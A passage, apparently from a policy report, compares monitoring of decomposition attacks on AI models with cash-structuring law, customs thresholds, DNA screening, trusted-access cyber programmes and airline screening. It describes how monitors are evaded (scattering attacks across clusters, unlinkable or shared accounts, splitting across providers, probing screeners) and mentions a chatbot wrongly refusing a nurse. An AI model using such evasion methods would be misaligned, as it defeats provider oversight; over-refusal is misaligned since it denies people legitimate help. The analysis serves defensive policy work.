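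Comparing new requests with clusters of past conversations saves computation. If 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. In tests, the system added a negligible delay for about 99% of requests.

Brown and colleagues hid cybersecurity attacks in simulated traffic to test a monitoring system that takes earlier requests into account. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The same model judging one conversation at a time caught 75% and wrongly interrupted 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and the model judging single conversations caught 55%, when each wrongly interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. The system also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

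The improvement is useful, but the false-alarm rates are still high for a live service. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrong interruptions among the 27,200 harmless conversations in one of these tests, which included only 272 harmful ones. Harmful conversations would probably be much rarer on a real service.

Six people with full knowledge of how the system worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that one attack could be scattered across several clusters, which delayed its review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems. The exercise also showed that the system caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. A longer history within one conversation didn't help in the same way beyond the first few thousand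 words.

Clustering works only if the parts of an attack resemble one another. It could group many similar attempts to break into one kind of system, but might miss an attack whose parts come from unrelated subjects. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't solve the problem of distributed attacks.

Even a perfect record may not show who is working together. If two employees each look up one of the salary averages, the company's log is the same whether or not they share the results. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies against attackers whose accounts the provider couldn't link. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests.

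### Linking activity to a person

Providers already act on whole accounts. Brown and colleagues (2025) take Anthropic's account bans in the GTG-1002 case as evidence that acting on accounts can disrupt a campaign even when each request looks legitimate. But they also note that Anthropic didn't describe how the group divided its work between identities, so the case doesn't show how well bans work against someone with many accounts.

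The same paper cites a February 2025 OpenAI report on people who used the company's models at every stage of fraudulent job applications. Millions of honest applicants also ask for cover letters and practice interview answers, so the fraud becomes apparent only from the pattern over many requests.

Anthropic has also described Clio, a system that groups large numbers of conversations by topic and can reveal coordinated abuse. According to Brown and colleagues, Clio's developers published no figures on how well it does this.

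An attacker can try to evade account-level monitoring by opening more accounts, but this may require more payment methods and verified identities, and switching between accounts can itself look unusual. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually use identity checks like those in banking. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity through payment details, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to multiply than user names.

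A monitor that links too many requests can also mistake several users for one. An office of 500 people may share one internet address, and one company account may serve thousands of customers through an app. Combining their requests could produce a full list of parts even though each person needed only one.

Misjudging an account also does more damage than misjudging a request. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of attackers and wrongly flags 3.6% of honest accounts. An unstopped attacker would do $1 million of damage, and a wrongful suspension costs $500. Suspending every flagged account would then cost about $18 per honest account, so it would be worthwhile only if at least one account in about 42,000 belonged to an attacker. If a person reviewed each flagged account first, at $30 each, and made no mistakes, the cost would fall to about $1.10 per honest account, and the monitor would be worthwhile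 with as few as one attacker in about 700,000 accounts.

### What the provider has to keep

A monitor can't use requests that the provider has deleted. If a service deletes conversations after 30 days, someone can collect the two salary averages two months apart, and the provider will never have both on record at once. Keeping conversations for a year would keep both on record, but it would also expose every honest user's conversations to staff, hackers and courts for longer.

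A monitor can store less than the full text of earlier requests. A running total needs only one number, and an inventory of the parts of an attack that a user has acquired needs only a yes or no for each part. But a record that someone has three of the four parts is itself sensitive, and if the conversations have been deleted, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether it is right. Keeping the most suspicious requests preserves some evidence, but these are also likely to include the user's questions about illness, crime or weapons.

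Monitoring across accounts goes further, since a model may read one person's conversation partly because of what strangers have asked. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a form of surveillance and warn that false alarms can interrupt users or send their conversations to human reviewers. A provider that promises customers not to keep their conversations must make an exception for safety monitoring or do without most of these methods.

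### Other providers and local models

A provider's records don't cover what a person does elsewhere. In the pairing experiments by Jones and colleagues, the stronger model's developer could have kept a complete history of the account and found nothing harmful in it. A model that runs on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any provider.

Companies could share signals about the accounts they ban, such as scrambled payment details that they can match without revealing the originals. This could stop someone from moving to a competitor after a ban. It would do much less against someone who splits a request across services, because there may be no ban or flag to share. For example, someone could work out a newcomer's salary by getting the team's average salary with the newcomer from one service and the average without the newcomer from another, though each service would have answered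 an ordinary question.

The services could find the connection only by sharing records of requests that neither considered suspicious, which in practice means records about nearly all their users. They would reveal less by sharing inventories instead of conversations, but they would need a common list of parts and a reliable way to tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

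## Legal rules against splitting

Governments had to deal with splitting long before AI developers did. The United States set a $10,000 reporting threshold for cash in the 1970s, and some people divide their deposits to stay below it. Lawmakers can add linked transactions together, make splitting a crime, or remove the threshold. Each remedy depends on conditions that an AI provider may lack, such as verified customer names.

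### Adding transactions together

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks and other financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The report gives investigators a record to search later. It doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing or stop the transaction.

The aggregation rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the government's online eCFR, requires an institution to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026. The institution must include transactions at all its domestic branches, but it totals cash coming in and cash going out separately. Suppose a café owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and her manager deposits $5,000 of the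 café's money at another branch that afternoon. If the bank knows both deposits are for the café, it must report them. It needn't report a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday would also trigger a report.

Because the period is only one day, someone who deposits $9,900 in cash on each of five business days can deposit $49,500 without triggering a report. A five-day period would catch this, but also every shop that deposits $2,500 a day in cash.

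The rule also depends on what the institution knows. A company that sends money through local agents asked FinCEN about a customer who had used two agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN answered that an institution must report transactions if it knows that they belong together and total more than $10,000. A company that never compares its agents' records may therefore have nothing to report.

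Identifying the customer is harder when companies are involved. FinCEN has also issued guidance on businesses with a common owner, following a ruling about a man with three companies. Each had its own account and tax number, but he regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. A bank can notice this only if it knows who owns each company. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), banks must generally identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a business customer, plus one person who controls it. If a company has five equal owners, none reaches 25%, so the bank need only identify the person in control.

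FinCEN relaxed the identity rules in February 2026, so banks no longer have to collect ownership details again each time an existing business customer opens another account. In November, FinCEN proposed making this permanent and letting banks get the details from third parties, as long as the customer certifies them.

In October 2026, FinCEN also dropped a 2020 plan for cryptocurrency held in private wallets. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026) explains that banks would have had to report transactions totalling more than $10,000 within 24 hours and collect details about the other party, who was often a stranger to the bank. FinCEN cited deregulation as its reason for the withdrawal, but the plan shows how an aggregation rule can require identity checks on people who aren't customers.

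The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, is more flexible. Firms must generally check the identity of an occasional customer who makes a transaction, or a set of linked transactions, worth at least €10,000. Transactions can count as linked if they share features such as origin, destination or purpose over a period of time. The regulation also bans traders from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for a purchase, even in instalments. For example, a jeweller can't accept three cash payments of €4,000 in different weeks for a €12,000 watch.

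The American rule uses a fixed day, which makes it easier to automate than a flexible test but also easier to plan around. Under a flexible test, two firms may reach different conclusions about the same payments.

### Making the splitting a crime

American law closes some of the gaps in its aggregation rule by making it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans this practice, called structuring. The regulations' definition, which QuickCEN reproduces, covers transactions of any amount, over one or more days and at one or more institutions, even if the total never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The five deposits of $9,900 would therefore be a crime if the depositor made them that size to avoid a report.

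The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

Since small deposits are legal, the offence depends on the person's purpose. In the leading case on what prosecutors must prove, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000,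 each from a different bank.

Ratzlaf knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. But the law at the time punished only someone who broke it "willfully", and courts disagreed about what that meant. According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, court decisions were uniform until 1993, when one appeals court let defendants argue that they hadn't known structuring was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) ruled, by five votes to four, that the government had to prove a defendant knew this. The majority thought people could have reasons for avoiding a report that weren't obviously wicked. One of its examples was a business owner who makes two smaller deposits a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit.

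Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring law. Prosecutors now have to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade the report. They no longer have to prove that the person knew structuring is a crime.

Bank records can show the first of these but not the other two. Suppose two shops each deposit $9,500 twice a week. One has insurance that covers only $10,000 of cash on the way to the bank, while the other wants to avoid reports. Their bank statements would look the same, so investigators have to find out why each shop made its deposits.

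### How enforcement reached lawful money

An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, is the best evidence of what happens when investigators rely on the pattern. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, published the audit, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), after press reports that the IRS was taking money from people it never charged with a crime. The IRS could do this through civil forfeiture, which requires probable cause to seize property and then proof only that a violation is more likely than not.

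The auditors examined 301 randomly selected investigations from the fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In each one, structuring was the main legal basis for a civil seizure. They could classify 278 of them:

| What the case files showed | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful source, with a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful source, with no other offence established | 231 | 83% |

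In the 231 cases in the last row, owners forfeited $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the lawful money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

Even if all 23 unclassified cases had involved illegal money, 84% of the full sample would still have involved lawful money. A more serious limitation is that the auditors could find only what the case files contained. They thought many of the deposit patterns were compelling and might indicate tax avoidance, so some owners may have committed offences that nobody established. The sample also leaves out cases where investigators relied mainly on another law, such as the one against money laundering, so it can't show how often people who structure deposits are hiding another crime.

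The IRS may still have been right about structuring in the 83% of cases, because structuring lawful money is illegal. In Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of IRS criminal investigations defended the programme on this ground. But the programme's stated goal was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and a series of small deposits was poor evidence that one was involved.

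Investigators usually interviewed owners only after seizing their money. Owners gave realistic defences or explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered them. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money pursued the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

The agencies also gained from seizures. Civil forfeitures from structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015 came to $57.5 million, and the Treasury had approved sharing 44% of that with other federal, state and local agencies. An agency that benefits from its own false alarms has less reason to reduce them. By contrast, European payment law tends to make the firm that skips a check pay for the resulting fraud.

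In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with such civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, and dropped to 22 in 2015. Starting in June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners they could ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

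A policy can change again, so some members of Congress wanted a law. In April 2017, they reintroduced the RESPECT Act, which aimed to limit IRS forfeitures where there was no underlying crime (Money Laundering News, 2017). Its main provisions became law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS can now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. Owners can also get a prompt court hearing. Congress left the offence itself unchanged, so prosecutors can still charge someone who structures lawful money.

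### Raising and lowering the threshold

Inflation has made the cash rule stricter without any decision by Congress. The threshold has been $10,000 since the 1970s, and $10,000 in 1970 would be worth more than $80,000 today. So banks now report many transactions that would have been far too small to report when the law passed.

Two bills, the House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025) and the Senate's *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise the threshold to $30,000. The House bill would also adjust the figure for inflation every five years. A House committee approved an amended text, which reached the full House in March 2026. In July, members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director for higher thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026), but FinCEN hadn't included the change in its own related proposal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott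 Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

With a $30,000 threshold, fewer honest businesses would appear in the reports, and fewer would have a reason to keep their deposits small. But someone could deposit up to $150,000 at one bank in a five-day week without triggering a cash report, compared with $50,000 now. Investigators would have to rely more on banks' separate reports of suspicious activity. The House bill would also raise the main threshold for those reports, from $5,000 to $10,000.

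Along parts of the border with Mexico, FinCEN has done the reverse. *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an order that covers cheque cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. From September 2026 to March 2027, they must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Someone who wants to send $9,000 without a report now needs at least ten transactions instead of one. Splitting takes more effort but can still work, and FinCEN encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be keeping below $1,000.

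A lower threshold that applies in a few places for six months costs much less than one that applies everywhere. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed reducing a record-keeping threshold from $3,000 to $250 for some transfers across the US border. They withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Keely (2026), in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, called the plan controversial.

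### Ending the customs exemptions for small parcels

Customs authorities have gone further and removed the threshold. Until 2025, people in the United States could import goods worth up to $800 a day free of duty. The exemption already had rules against splitting: the limit applied to everything one person imported in a day, and a single order did not qualify if the seller had divided it into separate shipments to get under the limit. To enforce these rules, customs officers would have had to connect parcels from different sellers, carriers and airports to the same buyer.

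President Trump suspended the exemption for goods from China in May 2025 and for other countries that August. His administration's reasons included drug smuggling and tariff evasion, so splitting was only part of the problem. The US Court of International Trade upheld the suspension in August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). The Supreme Court had already ruled that the same emergency law couldn't authorise tariffs on its own, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*, but the trade court held that ending an exemption withdraws a privilege and doesn't create a new duty. A Chinese report on the ruling, 卜's *美法院裁定特朗普有权对800美元以下商品征税，去年已征逾10亿美元*, adds that the government had collected more than $1 billion by the end of 2025 and that Congress has voted to end the exemption permanently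 from 2027. The revenue shows that the exemption covered a lot of trade, but not how much of it was split orders.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/382* (Council of the EU, 2026) removed the customs duty exemption for parcels worth up to €150. The Council argued that sellers were increasingly abusing the exemption by understating values and artificially splitting consignments, according to *Council formally abolishes €150 customs duty exemption for small parcels* (European Outdoor Group, 2026). Nearly 5.9 billion low-value packages entered the EU duty-free in 2025, according to *EU ends duty-free treatment for low-value e-commerce imports* (Pala, 2026).

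Removing the threshold works because customs duty is normally a percentage of value. If the rate is r and a seller divides an order into parcels worth v_1 and v_2, the total duty is

r·v_1 + r·v_2 = r·(v_1 + v_2),

which is the same as for one parcel. The seller gains nothing by splitting, so customs officers no longer need to find the other half of the order.

The EU won't have this system until its new customs data hub opens, which is expected in 2028. Since July 2026, it has charged a flat €3 for each type of item in a low-value parcel. Five T-shirts in one parcel cost €3 in duty, according to the European Commission (2026). Five parcels with one T-shirt each would presumably cost €15, so this charge discourages splitting within the low-value range.

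The €150 boundary still matters in the meantime, because customs charges the ordinary rate on parcels above it. At a 12% rate, which is typical for clothing, €200 worth of shirts would incur €24 in duty if sent in one parcel, but €6 if split into two parcels worth €100 each. Once the data hub is running, customs will charge ordinary duty from the first euro, so the duty will be €24 either way. Sellers will still be able to save money by understating values, at that rate €1.20 for every €10 they leave off a declaration.

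Customs authorities can process this many parcels because computers calculate the duty, and because online platforms and other businesses in the supply chain pay it instead of individual buyers. The new duty also raises money, whereas a cash report takes up a bank's time and may never interest an investigator. This helps explain why customs thresholds are disappearing while Congress considers raising the threshold for cash reports.

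Checking every AI request would give similar protection only against additive harm. It wouldn't stop someone from combining the two salary averages.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many commercial suppliers of custom-made DNA check who is ordering and whether the requested sequence matches one that could be dangerous. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that ran these checks. The framework applied to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and this threshold was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. A lower threshold leaves fewer orders unchecked, but it can also produce more false alarms for experts to review, because shorter sequences are less distinctive.

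Under American guidance, suppliers should also consider whether a customer has divided an order over time. This is an aggregation rule for complementary harm. To apply it, a supplier has to verify customers and keep records of their past orders. It still can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so suppliers need some way of sharing information to detect orders divided between them. They are reluctant to share too much, since their customers' orders can reveal commercial secrets.

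The American rules have been unsettled since May 2025, when an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline and had not issued a replacement by the end of the year. The planned reduction to 50 nucleotides was part of the framework under revision. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding screening duties for suppliers in the EU.

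### What AI providers would need

Banks can add up a customer's deposits because the law requires them to verify the customer's identity. An AI provider may have only an email address and a payment card. If another company builds an app on the provider's model, the provider may know that company but none of the app's users. The bank-style identity checks that Brown and colleagues suggest would help, but would also end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it.

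A bank sees only its own customers' deposits, but FinCEN can combine reports from many banks. TIGTA describes teams of federal, state and local officials who review this data to choose cases. AI providers have no equivalent central body, and their records would reveal far more about people than a cash report, which contains a name, an amount and a few other details.

Cash deposits are also easy to add up, whereas an AI provider would first have to decide which combinations of answers are dangerous, as DNA suppliers do for sequences. Chatbots cover far more subjects than DNA suppliers do, so a complete list of dangerous combinations is unrealistic.

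The provider's penalties are weaker, too. Suppose it detects 5% of people who split harmful tasks, and a new account costs them $50. A ban then has an expected cost of $2.50, which would hardly deter anyone. A $20,000 fine with the same chance of detection would have an expected cost of $1,000. A provider can refer serious cases to the police, but it can't impose fines or prison sentences. But it can close an account within minutes, without proving intent to a court. This speed matters because a provider can't take back a harmful answer, whereas investigators can sometimes recover money months later. Acting this quickly also makes mistakes more likely, and the IRS seizures show what can happen when owners can explain themselves only afterwards.

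Lawmakers could make it an offence to split requests to evade an AI system's safeguards, but the intent requirement would be hard to get right. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses a nurse's question about a drug dose, so she breaks it into smaller questions that the filter accepts. She would be guilty under a law modelled on the current structuring offence, because she knew about the filter and meant to get past it. The *Ratzlaf* standard would protect her only if she didn't know that splitting was illegal. A rule like the one Congress adopted for IRS seizures in 2019 would protect her better, because it would require evidence that she was trying to hide some other crime.

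## Trusted-user exemptions and random checks

A trusted-user exemption relaxes a check for a particular person or organisation rather than for a type of request, much as a bank customer's list of trusted payees relaxes checks on payments to them. For example, a provider that knows its user is a nurse has less need to guess why she is asking about a drug dose.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer exemptions of this kind for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or planning to break into it.

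### Who qualifies and what changes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April, it was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The programme now belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

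| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, testing repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and controlled research into weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Similar defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them |
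| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |

The main change for approved users is that classifiers refuse fewer of their requests. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), safeguards in the May version of the company's programme still blocked the theft of login details, the deployment of malicious software and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier, and keeps its safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, in place.

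Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small security-testing firm without industry accreditation that wants Red Team Access must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. It must also supply public information about its services and a document from recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It also considers whether an organisation might pass its access on or come under legal pressure to hand it over, according to Anthropic's October guidance.

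OpenAI matches the tier to the model as well as the user. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faces the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where fewer refusals require Red approval. This makes sense because a dishonest user could do more damage with a stronger model. Reduced refusals are also off by default, so an approved user has to turn them on before making a request. That keeps the exemption from applying to routine work, although anyone who takes over the account could turn them on too.

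### What the companies still watch

Approved users give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic requires most of them to let it keep their data to look for misuse, and by default it requires that human reviewers be able to check automated warnings. OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive models when it can't see how a customer uses them because of the customer's data settings or a third-party platform.

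Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their conversations. For these customers, the classifiers block less, and Anthropic also has less history to examine afterwards. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control, which would at least preserve a record.

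The companies' programme descriptions give no figures for how many approved users misuse their access or how many of those the monitoring catches. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Stolen, borrowed and multiple accounts

An identity check establishes who applied for access, but someone else may use the account later. OpenAI requires individual members to register a hardware security key, a physical device holding a sign-in credential that nobody can copy to another device. A member who removes the key can lose approval and has to verify their identity again. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach its models, at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived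 keys.

Limits on the number of users help for a similar reason. Suppose each user independently has a 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. An organisation with 75 users then has about a 7% chance of losing at least one account that year, compared with 2.5% for an organisation with 25 users.

These measures are less effective when the rightful holder shares the access. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies would test it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. One member was an Anthropic contractor whose access the group used, according to Fortune (2026), which also relied on Bloomberg's reporting.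 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. If the reports are right, checking the contractor's identity would have made no difference, because the contractor was a real person who had been given access.

Opening several accounts is harder under these programmes than on an ordinary service, because each person has to show an ID and each organisation has to submit a single application. The provider can still let people in by mistake. OpenAI had to withdraw access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. A group of people with genuine IDs could also apply separately and share whichever account the provider approved.

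### The Carnival Booth argument

Airport security faced this problem more than twenty years earlier. In 1999, the US aviation regulator introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which gave each passenger a secret risk score and selected the few per cent with the highest scores for closer checks. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that a terrorist group could defeat such a system without learning how it calculated the scores.

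Passengers notice when staff search them. A group could therefore send its members on harmless flights, see which of them the system repeatedly let through without a search, and choose one of those for the attack.

In the paper's model, an ordinary check catches 25% of attackers and a thorough search catches 75%. Let R be the probability that staff search the attacker at random and C the probability that the risk score leads to a search. The probability of catching the attacker is then

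0.75·(R + C) + 0.25·(1 − R − C) = 0.25 + 0.5·(R + C).

Suppose the airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers. If it chooses all of them at random, R is 8% and C is zero, so it catches 29% of attackers. If it uses the score to choose 6% and picks only 2% at random, an attacker who knows that the score will let him through has a C of zero, and the airport catches him 26% of the time. (The paper gives this difference as four percentage points, but its figures give three.) Profiling does better than random search only if C is above 6%.

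By the same formula, if attackers couldn't test the profile and its score picked out half of them, the airport would catch 51% of attackers, 22 points more than with random search. A profile that attackers have beaten does only three points worse than random search. The argument that profiling is worse therefore depends on nearly all attackers being able to find a member whom the system lets through.

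Chakrabarti and Strauss used a simulation to estimate how many test flights this would take. The real distribution of risk scores was secret, so they assumed several bell curves in which terrorists scored higher on average than other passengers. For each curve and each number of test flights, they simulated 7,000 attacks. Once the group required four test flights without a search, CAPS did worse than random selection. After six, the scores no longer helped to catch the attacker. A more accurate profile made little difference to these numbers.

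However, a more accurate profile makes a suitable member harder to find, and the simulated group could keep recruiting until it found one. If each member independently has a 90% chance of a high score, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one with a low score. If the chance of a high score is 50%, that figure rises to 97%.

### What the argument assumes

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, identified three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that the group has as many members as it needs and the system scores each one independently. The second is that a member's score stays the same between the test flight and the attack. The third is that the group attacks however poor its chances are.

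Without the last assumption, testing the system can reduce the danger. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of a high score. A thorough search would stop him 85% of the time and an ordinary check 20% of the time, and he will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he doesn't test the system, he estimates his chance as

0.6·0.15 + 0.4·0.80 = 41%,

so he goes ahead. If he takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance that he learns he has a high score. His chance of success is then only 15%, and he gives up. Otherwise, he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. His overall chance of success falls to 0.4·0.80 = 32%.

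This result depends on the number of attackers and the chance of success they will accept. With a second member whose score is independent, the chance that at least one of them has a low score is 64%, and the overall chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, but with these numbers the test flights help even a group of two. An attacker willing to go ahead with a 15% chance of success wouldn't be put off either. The example shows that a test can discourage an attacker, so the danger from individuals and small groups is smaller than *Carnival Booth* suggests, but the danger from larger groups remains.

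Both papers found that improving the ordinary check helps most, because everyone goes through it. In the *Carnival Booth* model, raising the ordinary check's catch rate from 25% to 40% would raise the random system's overall rate from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett reached the same conclusion after guessing that the profile selects half of all attackers, the ordinary check stops 20% and a thorough search stops 50%. With those numbers, improving the ordinary check by one percentage point stops one more attacker in a hundred if the thorough search improves by the same amount, compared with 0.3 more for a one-point improvement in the profile.

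A profile is also of little use if it triggers a search for the wrong thing. Airlines selected nine of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 for extra scrutiny, six of them because of the computer profile, and all nine boarded. The search at the time didn't look for the box cutters they carried.

For AI providers, the equivalent of the ordinary check is whatever checks still apply to trusted users. If a group puts forward five dishonest applicants and a provider rejects 90% of such applications, there is again a 41% chance that at least one is approved, provided the decisions are independent. Reviewers can reduce that chance by noticing links between applicants, but anyone refused by Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, so a failed attempt causes little delay. Monitoring then has to catch any dishonest users who were approved.

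### Keeping the draw secret

A random search works only if people have to decide what to do before they can find out whether they will be searched. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* responds to a news report that the bar code on American boarding passes revealed whether a passenger would get a full or a limited check. A passenger who can read the bar code doesn't need a test flight to find out. The commentary suggests making the random choice at the checkpoint, where a pair of dice would be enough, and notes that security staff could combine it with risk-based criteria.

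An AI provider can't keep trusted status secret from users, because they need to know which requests the system will accept, but it can hide which of their sessions a person will review. Users learn immediately from a refusal that a request has triggered a check, whereas they don't learn about a review done after the answer unless the provider acts on it. The drawback is that a later review can't stop the user from getting the answer.

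### When an attempt doesn't pay

A random check can deter people even if it would miss most of them. Let g be what someone gains from an undetected attempt, P the penalty if the check catches them, q the probability of a check and r the check's catch rate. If a caught offender also loses the gain, the expected payoff is

(1 − q·r)·g − q·r·P.

This is negative exactly when

q·r > g/(g + P).

Suppose an employee could gain €1,000 from a false expense claim and would lose €9,000 if caught. Making the claim loses money on average when the chance of being caught, q·r, is above 10%. If a check recognises 80% of false claims, the company has to check slightly more than one claim in eight to reach that level, and if it recognises half, more than one in five. If a check recognises fewer than one in ten false claims, even checking every claim isn't enough.

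The result doesn't depend on how many employees are dishonest, so the company can't reduce q just because false claims are rare, since they may be rare because of the checks. The result does assume that employees know roughly how likely a check is and weigh the gain against the risk. Someone who underestimates q, or who is desperate for money, may try anyway.

A higher penalty allows fewer checks. With a penalty of €999,000, q·r would need to be only 0.1%, so the company could check about one claim in 800 instead of one in eight. But each mistake would do far more damage. If 1% of checks on honest claims led to a wrongful penalty, the €9,000 penalty would fall on one honest claim in 800, at an average cost of about €11 per honest claim. The €999,000 penalty would fall on one in 80,000, at an average cost of about €12. Honest employees would lose about the same on average, but the larger penalty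 would ruin a few of them. Computer scientists study how to choose checks and penalties together under the name "audit games".

The formula also helps divide checks between targets of different value. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two storerooms at a time. A thief would gain €4,000 from the first and €1,000 from the second, and would lose €9,000 if caught. A guard who always watches the first room leaves the second unguarded. To deter both thefts, the guard needs to be in the first room more than 31% of the time and in the second more than 10%. A random schedule of 33% and 12% is enough, and leaves more than half the night for other work. This assumes that the guard always catches a thief in the same room and that the thief can't see where the guard is before breaking in.

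### How splitting changes random checks

Splitting a plan into parts gives random checks more chances to find it, if any single part reveals the whole. Suppose the office manager who can approve only small invoices divides a purchase into twenty instalments, each marked with its number in the series. An auditor who opens any one of them would see that it belongs to a larger purchase. If q·r is 5% for each invoice and the checks are independent, all twenty escape with probability

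0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

The auditor therefore discovers the plan about 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a single invoice. With the gain and penalty from the expense example, a 5% chance wouldn't deter one false claim, but 64% is far above the 10% needed for deterrence. The auditor could reach 10% with a q·r of only about 0.5% per invoice.

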